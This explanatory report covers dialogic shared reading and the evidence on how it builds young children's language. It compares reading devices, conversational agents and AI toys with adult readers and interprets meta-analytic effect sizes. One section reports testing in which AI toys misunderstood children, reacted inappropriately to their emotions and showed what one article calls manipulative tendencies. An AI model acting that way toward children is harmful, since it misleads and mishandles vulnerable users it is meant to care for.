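# Children's language development when devices replace adult shared reading: evidence, design and evaluation

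## Shared reading and the devices that now do part of it

Shared reading is an adult going through a book with a child or a small group of children, whether or not they talk about it. Parents, grandparents, teachers and librarians all do it. Researchers study it mainly as a way to build spoken language before children can read for themselves. Books contain words and sentence forms that seldom come up in everyday conversation, and the pictures give adult and child something to talk about. Devices can now do some of what the adult does. A tablet can read a story aloud, a smart speaker can ask questions about it, and some soft toys contain a chatbot that makes up stories on request.

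### One page, read two ways

In an invented picture book, a bear loses a boot. One page shows the bear on a riverbank with one bare foot, while a red boot drifts past a heron. In an ordinary session, a father reads the two lines of text aloud, his three-year-old daughter looks at the picture, and he turns the page. They finish the book in about five minutes. She may point at something and he may answer, but the session works the same way if neither does.

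Now the father reads the same page again, but this time he and the girl talk about it. He points at the water and asks what has happened. "Boot gone," says the girl. "Yes, it's gone," he says. "It's floating down the river. Can you say *floating*?" She says it, then adds that the bird is going to eat the boot. He asks why the bird would want a boot.

This second way is dialogic reading, a form of shared reading in which the reader asks questions, responds to the answers and involves the child in telling the story. Grover Whitehurst and his colleagues at Stony Brook, in New York, devised it in the 1980s and published the first experiment on it in 1988. In *The story so far*, a review of 46 studies, Pillinger and Vardy (2022) trace the method to three principles. The adult prompts the child to speak, gives feedback with information about the language, and asks for more as the child's language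 grows.

The father's first four moves follow a sequence that trainers teach as PEER. Reading Rockets' *Dialogic Reading*, a guide for parents and teachers, describes the steps. The adult prompts the child to say something about the book ("What's happened?"), evaluates the answer ("Yes"), expands it by rephrasing and adding information ("It's floating down the river"), and then repeats the prompt so that the child can use what the adult added ("Can you say *floating*?"). The expansion adds new language to the girl's own two words, so she hears a fuller version of something she already meant.

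A second acronym, CROWD, covers the kinds of prompt that can start the sequence. With the bear book they might go like this:

- Completion: the adult leaves a blank for the child to fill, usually in a rhyme or a repeated phrase. "He looked up high, he looked down low, where did Bear's red boot ___?"
- Recall: the adult asks about something in a book the child already knows. "What happened to Bear's boot, do you remember?"
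- Open-ended: the adult invites the child to talk about a picture. "Tell me what's going on here."
- Wh-: the adult asks a what, where, when, why or how question, often to teach a word. "What's this bird called?"
- Distancing: the adult ties the book to the child's own life. "Remember when you left your glove on the bus? What did we do?"

Recall and distancing prompts are harder because the answer is not on the page, and Reading Rockets advises adults to use them often only with four- and five-year-olds. The guide also recommends using the PEER sequence on nearly every page after the first reading of a book, with the adult reading less of the text aloud each time and letting the child tell more of the story. Pillinger and Vardy found that the most common programme ran for 5 to 15 minutes a day over six weeks, and that no study had tested what amount works best. Adults can learn the method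 from a video followed by role-play and group discussion, according to What Works Clearinghouse (2010), the US government's reviewer of education research.

### What each device can do with a child's answer

When the girl said the bird would eat the boot, her father immediately responded to her idea. A contingent response is a prompt reply that depends on what the child just said or did. When comparing reading devices, it is most useful to check for contingent responses first, because the devices differ far more in these than in voice quality.

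| Device | What happens on the bear page | Can it respond to the child? |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded narrator | A recorded voice reads the two lines | No |
| E-book with built-in features | A voice reads while the words light up; a tap on the heron plays its name or an animation | To taps, not to speech |
| E-book that prompts the parent | A note on the screen suggests a question about the boot | No, but the parent can |
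| Scripted agent | A voice asks what fell in the river, then plays a reply that a developer wrote in advance | Within the limits of the script |
| Language-model agent | A voice asks a question, and a large language model composes the reply on the spot | Yes, if the software makes out the child's words |
| Toy or robot with an agent inside | The same as for the agent it contains, with a face and perhaps some movement | As well as that agent can |

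The last three rows are conversational agents, software that takes in speech and answers in speech. A scripted agent uses speech recognition to turn the child's answer into text, compares the text with a list of answers the developer expected ("boot", "his shoe"), and plays the reply written for the matching answer. If nothing matches, it plays a general reply or a hint. So "boot gone" might get a good reply, but the girl's remark about the hungry bird would probably get something like "Good try! Look at the river," which is prompt but unrelated to what she said.

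A language-model agent also begins by transcribing the child's speech. It then passes the child's words, usually with the text of the story and the designer's instructions, to a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations of it), and a synthetic voice speaks the result. Such an agent could follow up on the hungry bird, but nobody checks its sentences before the child hears them. Both kinds of agent also depend on transcription, which is harder with small children because they mumble, trail off and mispronounce words. Cambridge researchers who observed under-fives with generative AI toys over a year found that the toys could misunderstand children and react inappropriately to their emotions, but also saw some potential for supporting language, according to *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) from CHIA, the university's centre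 for human-inspired AI.

Toys and robots have their own row because they have a physical body, though their software may be the same as on a phone. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) describes three that testers tried for the US nonprofit Common Sense Media: Grem, a plush alien; Bondu, a stuffed dinosaur; and Miko 3, a robot. They are essentially chatbots in the form of a stuffed animal or a friendly machine. A US senator brought a Miko to a committee hearing in January 2026 as an example of what worried her. Some AI toys also store past conversations, according to *AI in the Toy Box* (Common Sense Media, 2026). In theory, a toy could use these to follow the third principle of dialogic reading, asking for more as the child's language grows, but only if a designer has built it to do so.

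The categories describe software, and a single tablet can run software from the first five. A label such as "interactive" is little help to a buyer, because it fits both an e-book with a heron the child can tap and an agent that can discuss what herons eat.

### What a study can measure

Suppose the girl hears the bear story from one of these devices and a researcher wants to know whether she learned anything. The researcher could test story comprehension, which is how well she understands and remembers that story, for example by asking why Bear had a cold foot. The researcher could also test words from the book, perhaps by asking her to point to the heron among four pictures, or measure general language skill with a test not tied to any one book. Some of these tests are receptive, covering the language a child understands. In the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test, for example, the child hears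 a word and points to the matching picture. Others are expressive, covering the language a child produces, as when the child has to name the picture herself.

A child can improve in story comprehension, knowledge of a book's words or general vocabulary without improving in the others. She can follow a story perfectly using words she already knew. She can also learn "heron" from a book and score no higher on a general vocabulary test, which samples a few dozen of the thousands of words she might know. Effects are easiest to show on tests of the book's own words, especially when the comparison children never saw the book. Such tests are also very common. Pillinger and Vardy describe an earlier review of 30 dialogic reading studies, 27 of which used tests that researchers had made to fit the programme. These tests are a fair way to check whether a programme taught what it set out to teach, but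 a parent who hopes a device will help a child's language in general needs broader evidence too.

Researchers also record story-related talk, meaning anything the child says aloud about the story during reading, prompted or not. Children can talk a great deal during a session without showing any gain on later tests.

To compare results across different tests, researchers convert them to an effect size, the difference between two groups' average scores measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose 20 children use a reading app for six weeks and 20 others do not, and then all of them take a 40-item vocabulary test. The app group averages 22 and the other group 20, and the standard deviation within each group is 5. The effect size, written d, is (22 − 20) / 5 = 0.4. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average child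 in the app group did better than about 66% of the comparison group. Many papers instead report g, which is d with a small correction for sample size and is 0.39 in this example.

Readers can't tell from an effect size what the test was. An effect of 0.4 means six points on a standardised test with a standard deviation of 15 points, but one word on a quiz of ten words from the bear book with a standard deviation of 2.5. Small samples also make estimates imprecise. With 20 children in each group, the 95% confidence interval around an effect of 0.4 runs from roughly −0.2 to 1.0, so the true effect could be nil or very large. Most of the studies that Pillinger and Vardy reviewed had 30 to 40 participants, so a single study is seldom conclusive.

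The meaning of an effect size also depends on what the comparison children did. If the 20 comparison children carried on as usual, they are a passive control. If they spent the same number of minutes on another worthwhile activity, such as counting games with the same researcher, they are an active control. An advantage over a passive control mixes the effect of the reading app with the effects of extra attention and novelty, and an active control removes much of the effects of attention and novelty. In studies of reading devices, the comparison group can also hear the same book from an adult. A device could do better than no story and still do worse than a parent. The passive control is the closer match for a device that will fill half an hour in which nobody would have read, but a family thinking of having a device read the bedtime story needs the comparison with an adult.

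### How many families read, and how many have the devices

Most families with young children still read together, but fewer do it every day. BookTrust, a British reading charity, surveyed 3,508 parents and carers of children aged 0 to 8 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in the autumn of 2025. *Trends, drivers and inequalities in UK childhood reading* (Chu and Davis, 2026) reports that 49% of children who had ever shared a book with an adult did so daily, down from 60% in 2021. The share who did so on four or more days a week fell less, from 80% to 75%. For children up to two, these figures include playing with a book.

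American figures show a fall and a partial recovery. Heubeck (2026), in *Kids Are Entering Preschool More Comfortable With Screens Than Books*, cites a Rutgers University survey of parents of three- to five-year-olds. Before the pandemic 85% read to their children, during it 65% did, and by December 2023 the figure was back up to 73%. Rates were still below the old level through 2024, according to NIEER's *Parent-Child Shared Book Reading With Preschoolers During and After the COVID-19 Pandemic*, from the Rutgers institute that ran the survey. The same analysis links every ten extra printed books in the home to 8% higher odds of frequent reading, and finds no such link for e-books. (Families who like reading buy more books, so the printed books may not be the cause.)

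In the BookTrust survey, 90% of parents reported high enjoyment of reading with their child, which suggests that dislike of reading is not the main obstacle. In a HarperCollins survey reported by Fortune, fewer than half of parents of under-13s called reading aloud "fun for me", but that survey covers older children and words the question differently. When the Rutgers researchers asked what gets in the way, 39% of parents said they were too tired, 36% said the child would not sit still and 33% said the child preferred screens. A machine that reads aloud is an obvious remedy for parents' tiredness. Toy makers target the preference for screens, and Bondu tells buyers on its website to "say goodbye to screens".

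Most American homes with young children already have a device that can display e-books. Common Sense Media's *The 2025 Common Sense Census* (2025) found that 40% of American children have a tablet by age two. Morning Consult's *Gen Alpha 2026 Media and Entertainment Trends* (2026) reported that in May 2026, 62% of US parents of children aged 0 to 3 said their child had access to a tablet at home or school, as did 72% of parents of children aged 4 to 6.

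Voice assistants are less common. In Pew Research Center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch*, a US survey of May 2025, parents reported that 12% of children under two ever used one, as did 27% of those aged two to four and 36% of those aged five to seven. Only 3% of five- to seven-year-olds used AI chatbots, and Pew did not report chatbot use for younger children. Surveys with looser wording give much higher numbers. *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025), published by Common Sense Media a few months earlier, reported that one in three young children use AI for learning.

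Chatbot use has probably grown since then, but how much is unclear. Pew's figure for all children aged 5 to 12 was 8%, and a year later Morning Consult found that 31% of children aged 0 to 12 had used a chatbot for homework or learning in the previous three months. Some of that gap must come from differences in method. In the Morning Consult survey, only 27% of parents of children aged 0 to 3 said their child spent no time on social media, which is hard to believe unless many parents counted their own use while holding the child.

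By early December 2025, 15% of US parents of children aged 0 to 8 had bought an AI toy, and another 10% said they definitely planned to, according to a Common Sense Media poll of 1,004 parents that Klein reports. *Half of children have AI toys despite safety concerns* (2026), from the UK's national standards body, BSI, reports that half of British children have had an AI-enabled toy or learning device bought for them. But BSI polled parents of children up to 16 and counted tablets as well as robots, so the US figure is the better guide to purchases for children of the age at which adults read to them. All of these figures are counts of devices that families own or use, so a child who asks a speaker for a song counts the same as one who hears a story from it every night.

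## How much adult shared reading adds to children's language

A device that takes over some of the reading should help children's language at least as much as the adult it replaces, so judging one requires knowing how much adults help. In trials, researchers teach some parents or teachers to read in a more conversational way, then compare the children's language with that of children whose adults had no such training. In correlational studies, they ask families how much they read and check whether children who hear more books also know more words. Trials are much better at separating the effect of reading from other differences between families. But the comparison children usually hear books too, because their parents aren't asked to stop reading. Most trials therefore measure how much conversational reading adds to ordinary reading, rather than how much reading helps overall, which is what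 parents tend to ask.

### The 1988 experiment

Grover Whitehurst's first trial of dialogic reading involved 29 middle-class children from the Long Island suburbs, aged 21 to 35 months, whom he and his colleagues randomly divided into two groups. According to the Associated Press' *Method Helps Children Develop Language From Picture Books*, parents in one group attended two half-hour training sessions. They learned to ask open-ended questions, build on the child's answers, and praise and correct the child. Trainers also told them to do less straight reading and ask fewer questions that a child could answer by pointing. The other parents had no training. Parents in both groups then read to their children the same amount for a month.

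At the end of the month, the children of trained parents scored about eight and a half months ahead of the others on a test of talking about objects, and six months ahead on a test of naming them. Nine months later they were still six months ahead on both. They also spoke in longer utterances, with more phrases and fewer single words (Noble, Cameron-Faulkner and colleagues, 2020, *The Impact of Interactive Shared Book Reading on Children's Language Skills*).

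Both groups read equally often, so the amount of reading cannot explain the gap. The gap is strikingly large for an hour of training, but it may be exaggerated because the experiment was small. With 14 or 15 children in each group, a difference must be about three quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant in a simple comparison. If the true effect were 0.3 standard deviations, most experiments this small would miss it, and the few that reached significance would show an effect more than twice that size.

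### What the later trials add up to

Other teams repeated the experiment with older children, poorer families and other languages. Reviewers have since averaged the results in meta-analyses, which usually give larger studies more weight. *Added Value of Dialogic Parent-Child Book Readings* (Mol, Bus and colleagues, 2008) pooled 16 studies in which some parents learned dialogic reading and the others read as usual. The children of trained parents scored 0.59 standard deviations higher on expressive vocabulary, though only nine studies and 322 children contributed to that figure. Across all vocabulary measures the effect was 0.42. It was 0.50 among two- and three-year-olds but only 0.14 among children of kindergarten age. It was also much smaller among children whose family income or mother's education put them at risk of language and literacy problems (0.13) than among other children (0.53).

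*Shared picture book reading interventions for child language development* (Dowdall, Melendez-Torres and colleagues, 2020) pooled 19 randomised trials with 2,594 caregiver-child pairs, and in all of them the researchers worked through the caregiver. It excluded studies without random assignment, which Mol and colleagues had accepted. Expressive language improved by 0.41 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.61) and receptive language by 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40). Unlike the 2008 review, this one found no sign that the child's age or the parents' education changed the benefit. Six of the trials also measured how skilfully caregivers shared books afterwards, and this skill improved by 1.01, much more than the children's language did.

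The amount of training caregivers receive seems to matter. Dowdall and colleagues split the trials by how long caregivers were trained, not by how long they then read to the child. Where training took more than an hour, the effects were 0.54 for expressive and 0.34 for receptive language. Where it took less, they were 0.19 and 0.09, and neither differed reliably from zero. The difference between long and short training was not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for expressive language and 0.11 for receptive), so brief training probably achieves little, but these trials don't establish that.

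The largest trial in the set, an Australian programme called Let's Read, gave mothers some of the briefest training. Nurses discussed shared reading with them for about five minutes during routine check-ups, and the researchers found no long-term benefit when they tested the children at age four. It was also the only one of the 19 trials that followed children for more than a year. A five-minute conversation is a poor test of dialogic reading, so this null result is mostly evidence against such brief training.

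The estimate of 0.41 may be a little high. At least two of the trials counted what the child said during shared reading as expressive language, and dialogic reading prompts children to talk more during reading. Only four of the 19 reports described the randomisation well enough for the reviewers to rate it as sound. Another meta-analysis of randomised trials, by Barone and colleagues in 2019, found effects about half as large, at 0.21 for expressive and 0.19 for receptive vocabulary, from 19 studies with 3,556 children. Galea and colleagues (2025) cite those figures in *Home-based shared book reading and developmental outcomes in young children*.

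### Why the largest review found a smaller effect

*The impact of shared book reading on children's language skills* (Noble, Sala and colleagues, 2019) was broader in scope. It pooled 54 studies with 5,569 children aged seven or under and found an overall effect of 0.194. Parents, teachers or researchers could do the reading, with one child or a group, and the outcomes included early reading skills such as hearing the separate sounds in words. Studies did not need random assignment, but they did need a control group and, unlike in the 2008 review, a language test before the programme as well as after it. Removing implausibly extreme results (one effect size was −29) lowered the estimate from 0.28 to 0.24, and removing seven more that strongly influenced the average lowered it to 0.19.

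In their analysis, the effect did not vary significantly with the skill tested, the person reading, the use of dialogic techniques, the length of the programme or the family's social background. It did vary with the type of control group and with whether the two groups started at the same level. The effect was 0.263 against passive controls, almost exactly what Dowdall and colleagues found for receptive language, but only 0.028 against active controls, with a confidence interval from −0.157 to 0.212.

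The other reviews could not show this. Dowdall and colleagues accepted both kinds of control group but did not analyse them separately. Mol and colleagues removed one study because the comparison children had received a language activity of their own.

To explain this near-zero result, Noble and colleagues suggest that the gains in other studies may come from extra attention and novelty rather than from reading itself. That may well be part of it, but some of their active controls also included activities that could build language. Alongside structured play and hand-eye exercises, there was joint writing, training in the sounds of words, and elaborative reminiscing, in which a parent talks with the child in detail about things they have done together. In a 2010 trial with low-income families, Reese and colleagues found that reminiscing improved children's narrative skills more than dialogic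 reading did. A comparison between two activities comes out near zero if both help about equally, as well as if neither helps.

The active-control figure doesn't distinguish between these cases. It rests on 12 studies, and its confidence interval extends to 0.21, so it doesn't exclude an effect as large as the overall average of 0.194. It gives good reason to doubt that shared reading has a large advantage over other things an adult might do with a child for the same amount of time, but it doesn't support replacing reading with nothing.

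Noble and colleagues caution against dismissing shared reading. The programmes they reviewed most often lasted six to eight weeks, while the studies that link reading to language growth over time usually follow families for years. They recommend trials of 6 to 12 months with controls that do not involve language, such as physical exercise. This is reasonable, although longer programmes in their own data did not produce reliably larger effects. Perhaps too few of the programmes were long enough to show a difference.

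They also found no significant effect at follow-up. The nine studies that tested children again later gave an average effect of about 0.14, not far below the 0.19 measured straight after the programmes, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the gains last or fade.

### A larger trial of the original idea

In 2020 some of the same researchers published a trial that nearly repeated the 1988 experiment with five times as many children. Noble and colleagues recruited 150 children aged two and a half to three in North West England and registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. They randomly assigned families to dialogic reading, another interactive style called pause reading, or a control group. Every family received the same 20 books and was asked to read for six weeks. The two interactive groups watched a video demonstrating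 the techniques, while the control group's video only gave advice on making reading part of daily life.

The parents learned what the videos taught equally well regardless of their education. But the children in the interactive groups gained no more in spoken language, understanding, grammar comprehension or average length of utterance than the control children, who were also hearing stories from a parent.

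The researchers were reasonably confident in ruling out an effect of 0.5 or more on the first three measures, but they had analysed utterance length for only 47 children, too few to draw the same conclusion. The trial is therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as the one reported in 1988, at least from a short video and six weeks of reading. It does not rule out an effect of 0.2 or 0.3, so designers could not take it as proof that reading style makes no difference.

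### Storytelling, and who does the reading

Vocabulary tests miss some of what children might learn from talking about books. *The effects of interactive reading on young children's narrative abilities* (Xing, Tang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 25 experiments with 2,886 children aged three to six and examined how well the children could tell a story themselves. Interactive reading improved this ability, with an average effect of 0.425. The effect was larger in longer programmes, rising from 0.267 for those of eight weeks or less to 0.644 for those of 17 weeks or more, as we would expect if the reading itself caused the improvement.

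Results varied a lot among the 25 studies, and the reviewers rated only seven as having a low risk of bias. They also treated the 123 results from these studies as if they were independent, which probably makes the average look more precise than it is. Most of the experiments took place in schools, so they provide weaker evidence about bedtime reading.

In the same review, effects varied widely with who read to the child: 0.675 for other children, 0.597 for parents, 0.459 for researchers and 0.164 for teachers. *To read or not to read* (Mol, 2010), an earlier meta-analysis of classroom reading, similarly reports an effect of 0.54 on oral language across 31 experiments and quasi-experiments with 2,049 children, but found that researchers' results were not replicable in natural classroom settings. Teachers have a whole class to run and may know less about the theory behind the programme. Noble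 and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between types of reader in their meta-analysis, so the size of this drop is uncertain. Even so, results from trials with expert readers are an unreliable guide to what an ordinary adult will achieve.

### What goes along with being read to

None of these trials shows what a child would lose if nobody read to her. The closest evidence is correlational. *Joint Book Reading Makes for Success in Learning to Read* (Bus, van IJzendoorn and Pellegrini, 1995) combined 29 studies of how often parents read to preschoolers and found an association of d = 0.59 with language and literacy, equivalent to about 8% of the variation between children.

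Galea and colleagues updated this evidence for children who had not started school. They identified 46 studies, 28 of which reported usable correlations, covering nearly 25,000 children with an average age of about two and a half. They excluded programmes in which specialists taught techniques such as dialogic reading. On a scale from −1 to 1, home reading correlated at 0.38 with language overall and at 0.31 with vocabulary. The frequency of reading correlated at 0.26 with expressive vocabulary. A child whose parents read one standard deviation more often than average would therefore be expected to score about a quarter of a standard deviation above average on expressive vocabulary.

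Some of this is surely a real effect of reading, but nobody can say how much. Parents who read a lot may also talk a lot, and they tend to have more education. A talkative toddler who loves books gets more of them. More than half of the 28 studies either did not mention the family's social and economic position or left it out of the analysis, and most of those that did examine it found that it was related to home reading or to the child's development. United Way Australia, a charity that runs a book-gifting scheme, helped fund the review, and its chief executive was among the authors. (This is no reason to doubt the arithmetic, but it may bear on how warmly the review recommends home reading.)

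The correlations reflect years of family life, whereas the trials mostly last weeks. The correlations could therefore be a better guide to what reading does over a childhood, but every other difference between families also has years to affect children's language. The correlations should not serve as a target for a device, because a company that compared its heavy users with its light users would find much the same pattern whether or not its product taught anything.

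### Where the average child would stand

Effect sizes are easier to picture as percentiles. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.41 puts the average trained child at about the 66th percentile of untrained children, instead of the 50th. This percentile is the area under the curve to the left of the effect size, which can be calculated in a spreadsheet with NORM.S.DIST(0.41, TRUE). The What Works Clearinghouse publishes the same conversion as an "improvement index", the number of percentile points above 50, which is 16 here.

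| Result | Effect size | Average trained child's percentile among untrained children | Points on a test with a standard deviation of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mol and colleagues, expressive vocabulary | 0.59 | 72nd | 9 |
| Dowdall and colleagues, expressive language, over an hour of training | 0.54 | 71st | 8 |
| Dowdall and colleagues, expressive language, all trials | 0.41 | 66th | 6 |
| Dowdall and colleagues, receptive language, all trials | 0.26 | 60th | 4 |
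| Noble and colleagues, passive controls | 0.263 | 60th | 4 |
| Noble and colleagues, all studies | 0.194 | 58th | 3 |
| Noble and colleagues, active controls | 0.028 | 51st | Less than 1 |
| Xing and colleagues, storytelling | 0.425 | 66th | 6 |

Percentiles can make a modest effect look dramatic, because people imagine every child passing 16 others. The two groups' scores still mostly overlap. If one trained and one untrained child are picked at random, the trained child will have the higher score about 61% of the time with an effect of 0.41, and about 55% of the time with an effect of 0.194. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

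### A benchmark for a device

Most of the trials compared trained adults with adults who went on reading in their usual way, so an app that did as well as an untrained parent would score zero, though it might still read well. A gain of 0.3 over no story at all does not show that an app matches a trained parent, whose 0.3 is a gain over ordinary reading. The figures also come mainly from tests that are not tied to one book, so they are not comparable with a device's results on the words in its own stories.

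A reasonable benchmark for a device meant to do what a trained adult does is an effect of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations on a test of general language skill, measured at the end of a programme lasting several weeks and compared with families who carry on as usual. An effect of that size would put the average child between the 58th and 66th percentiles of the comparison group. It is safer to plan for the lower half of the range, since the effects in the broadest review and in Barone's randomised trials were both near 0.2. If the comparison group does another worthwhile activity with an adult, the evidence supports expecting an effect between 0 and 0.2.

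## Which reading behaviours help children learn

The trials of dialogic reading taught parents a set of behaviours together, so a designer can't tell from a gain of 0.2 to 0.4 which ones a device needs to copy. Identifying them requires experiments in which researchers change one behaviour and keep the rest of the session the same. For several behaviours, few such experiments exist, and the evidence is mainly correlational.

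### Questions, easy and hard

A question can make a child search the picture, think about the plot, or recall a word instead of just hearing it again. Psychologists call this kind of recall retrieval practice. Laboratory studies have repeatedly shown that it helps children with developmental language disorder, a lasting difficulty in learning language, to learn new words. *Word Learning in Children With Developmental Language Disorder* describes an attempt to use the technique in a picture book.

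Blewitt and colleagues' *Shared book reading* (2009) reports the best-known experiments on question type. Adults read to three-year-olds and asked questions about unfamiliar words in the story. Some questions were easy, like "Which one is the heron?", and others demanded more thought, like "Why would a heron stand in the water?" Children learned to recognise and say more of the new words when the adult asked about them. Neither the difficulty of the questions nor their timing during the reading affected this kind of learning.

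In *Shared book reading*, the order of questions mattered for one outcome. Children gave better definitions of the words afterwards when adults had asked easy questions as a word first appeared and harder ones later. The result is plausible, since a child can't reason about herons until she knows which bird is the heron. But it comes from the second of two experiments, which divided only 50 children among different kinds of questioning. The children in both experiments (59 in the first) attended four affluent suburban preschools, and those who already had large vocabularies learned the most.

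Adults don't seem to move from easy to hard questions very often. *Extra-textual talk in shared book reading* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2012) found that 40 parents, who each read four books with their four-year-olds, asked relatively few questions of any kind. Teachers ask more, but *Teachers' use of questions during shared book reading* (Deshmukh, Zucker and colleagues, 2021) found that children could answer most of the questions correctly or with a single word. Why-questions produced more wrong answers, which the researchers considered a suitable level of challenge. Even a scripted agent could do better, because it could move from easy to hard questions just by counting how often the child has heard the book.

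### Repeating and defining new words

A child who hears "heron" once, in a sentence about a boot, gets little information about what the word means. Repetition gives her more chances to connect the word with the bird, and a short definition ("a heron is a tall bird that catches fish") means she doesn't have to guess.

Marulis and Neuman (2010), in *The Effects of Vocabulary Intervention on Young Children's Word Learning*, pooled 67 studies of vocabulary teaching before and during kindergarten and found an average effect of 0.88 standard deviations, which would put the average taught child at the 81st percentile of untaught children. Programmes that combined explicit teaching, such as giving definitions, with implicit teaching, such as meeting the words in a story, had larger effects. The studies compared also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that gave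 definitions to only one group. The average also relies heavily on tests written by the studies' own researchers, which gave larger effects than standardised tests did.

Children who can't yet read remember words from a book immediately afterwards but later forget most of them, as Luna (2022) notes in a dissertation on how questions and the timing of words affect retention. A device that tests a child's new words at the end of the story and reports the score to her parents will therefore overstate how much she will retain. Bringing back a word such as "heron" two days later probably helps more than saying it three extra times on the same evening, and software can do this more reliably than a tired parent.

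Parents also introduce rare words when they talk about a book. According to *Shared Storybook Reading and Oral Language Development*, mothers of five-year-olds used more uncommon words, beyond those in the text, when reading stories than at meals or during play. The proportion of such words predicted the children's vocabulary in second grade, though mothers who know many rare words also differ from other mothers in other ways.

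### Replies that depend on the child

A contingent response is prompt, so it arrives while the child still has the subject in mind, and related in meaning, so it adds new language to something she is already thinking about. Experimenters have tested contingent responses more directly than most other reading behaviours, mostly by comparing a live person with a screen.

Young infants can hear the differences between speech sounds in any language, but between 6 and 12 months they become much worse at telling foreign sounds apart. *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) examined this decline in nine-month-olds from English-speaking American homes, who attended 12 laboratory sessions of 25 minutes over four weeks. In each session, a native speaker of Mandarin read from children's books for ten minutes and played with toys for fifteen, using the babies' names and often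 making eye contact. A control group had the same sessions in English.

The babies then heard a repeating Mandarin consonant that sometimes changed to a similar one that English doesn't distinguish from it. They had learned that turning their heads when the sound changed would let them see a mechanical toy. Those who had heard Mandarin scored 65.7% and the English group scored 56.7%, while guessing would give 50%. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations, although only 21 babies completed the experiment. The Mandarin group did as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives.

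In a second experiment, the same four people presented the same books and toys on professionally made DVDs instead of in person, filmed so that they seemed to look at the baby. Some babies saw and heard the recordings and others only heard them. Neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English, even though the recordings contained about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with 33,000 in the live sessions.

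These results show that hearing language from a recording was not enough at nine months, but they don't isolate the effect of contingent response. The live Mandarin speakers were also physically present, and babies paid more attention to them, averaging 3.5 on a five-point attentiveness scale, compared with 2.8 for the video and 1.5 for sound alone. The researchers also randomly assigned babies only within each experiment, so the live and recorded groups were separate samples.

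Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff used video chat to test whether children can learn from an adult who responds to them but is not in the room. They randomly assigned 36 two-year-olds to learn new verbs from a person in the room, from a person on a live video call, or from a recording of the same person teaching a different child. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes how the experimenter performed an unfamiliar action, such as turning something in an odd way, while saying "I'm *meeping* this toy". The children later saw two actions side by side on a screen and heard a voice ask where the meeping was. Children taught in the room or on the live call learned the verbs, and those who watched the recording did not, according to *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers’ Ability to Learn Language* (2013), a press release from SRCD, the society that published the study.

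This is a much better test because the live call and the recording were both on a screen and contained similar talk, but only the person on the live call was responding to the child. Still, each group had only about a dozen children.

A larger experiment, Troseth and colleagues' *Let's Chat* (2018), gave a less encouraging result. It involved 176 children aged about 24 or 30 months, and varied separately whether the speaker was in the room or on video and whether she responded to the child. In the responsive conditions she used the child's name and paused if the child became distracted, and in the unresponsive conditions she smiled and talked on a fixed schedule. She put one unfamiliar object in an opaque bucket and another in a clear bin, then looked into the bucket and said she could see "a modi". The child could see only the wrong object, and so had to use the speaker's gaze to work out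 what a modi was.

Children aged 24 and 30 months learned the word from a responsive speaker in the room. The 30-month-olds also learned it from an unresponsive speaker in the room. Neither group learned it from video, even when the speaker on the screen responded to them. At 30 months, children learned better when the speaker was in the room, and responsiveness made no significant difference. At 24 months, the four conditions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the findings rest on which groups did better than guessing, which is weaker evidence.

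The two video experiments differed in ways that could explain the conflict. Children in Roseberry's experiment first played with the person on the screen and heard each verb 12 times, whereas those in Troseth's had no video warm-up and heard "modi" four times. Roseberry also tested children on a screen, while Troseth's test required them to transfer the word from a picture on a monitor to a real object. In earlier work by Troseth's group, two-year-olds followed the directions of a person on video about as well as those of a person in the room, after she had spent five minutes chatting with the parent and playing Simon Says with the child. Troseth and colleagues also cite two studies in which toddlers were more likely to learn words from video chat when an adult beside them showed them how to respond to the person on the screen. A reply from someone on a screen probably helps a toddler only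 once she has realised that the person is talking to her.

These experiments all used video calls with a person, so they show what a human reply can do through a screen but not whether software can do the same. They also tested only babies and toddlers. Preschoolers can learn vocabulary from *Sesame Street*, which doesn't respond to them, so a contingent response is probably useful but not essential for a four-year-old.

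### Counting conversational turns

For older children, most of the evidence comes from recordings made at home. In *Beyond the 30-Million-Word Gap*, Romeo, Leonard and colleagues (2018) asked the parents of 36 children aged four to six to record a Saturday and a Sunday with a small recorder. Software counted the words adults spoke, the child's utterances and the conversational turns. It counted a turn whenever an adult and the child spoke one after the other within five seconds. The researchers then took each child's highest hourly totals.

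Conversational turns correlated at 0.51 with the children's scores on standardised language tests, compared with 0.36 for adult words and 0.34 for the children's own utterances. Children who had experienced more turns also showed more activity in Broca's area, a region at the front left of the brain that is important for language, while they listened to short stories in a brain scanner. This link held after the researchers allowed for the family's social position, the child's IQ and how much the adults and child each spoke.

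It is unclear whether talking *with* a child matters more than talking *to* her, because the 95% confidence intervals, 0.21 to 0.81 for conversational turns and 0.04 to 0.69 for adult words, largely overlap. A child who speaks well is also easier to have a conversation with. Donnelly and Kidd followed 122 children from 9 to 24 months in *The Longitudinal Relationship Between Conversational Turn-Taking and Vocabulary Growth* and found that the influence seemed to run both ways, with turns predicting vocabulary growth and vocabulary predicting turns.

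In most later work, conversational turns are also the better predictor. *Shaping linguistic input in parent‐infant interactions* cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which turns and children's own vocalisations had stronger links with later language than the number of adult words. In a preschool classroom, *A year in words* linked turn-taking to how much children vocalised in the same five minutes and to how much their vocabulary grew over the year. A study of 28 babies, *Your turn, my turn. Neural synchrony in mother–infant proto-conversation*, found that those who took more turns with their mothers at four to six months had larger vocabularies at two. Vocabularies were also larger where there were fewer mother-to-infant overlaps, one of two kinds of overlap the researchers counted. These findings are all correlations, so they do not show that turn-taking caused the gains in language.

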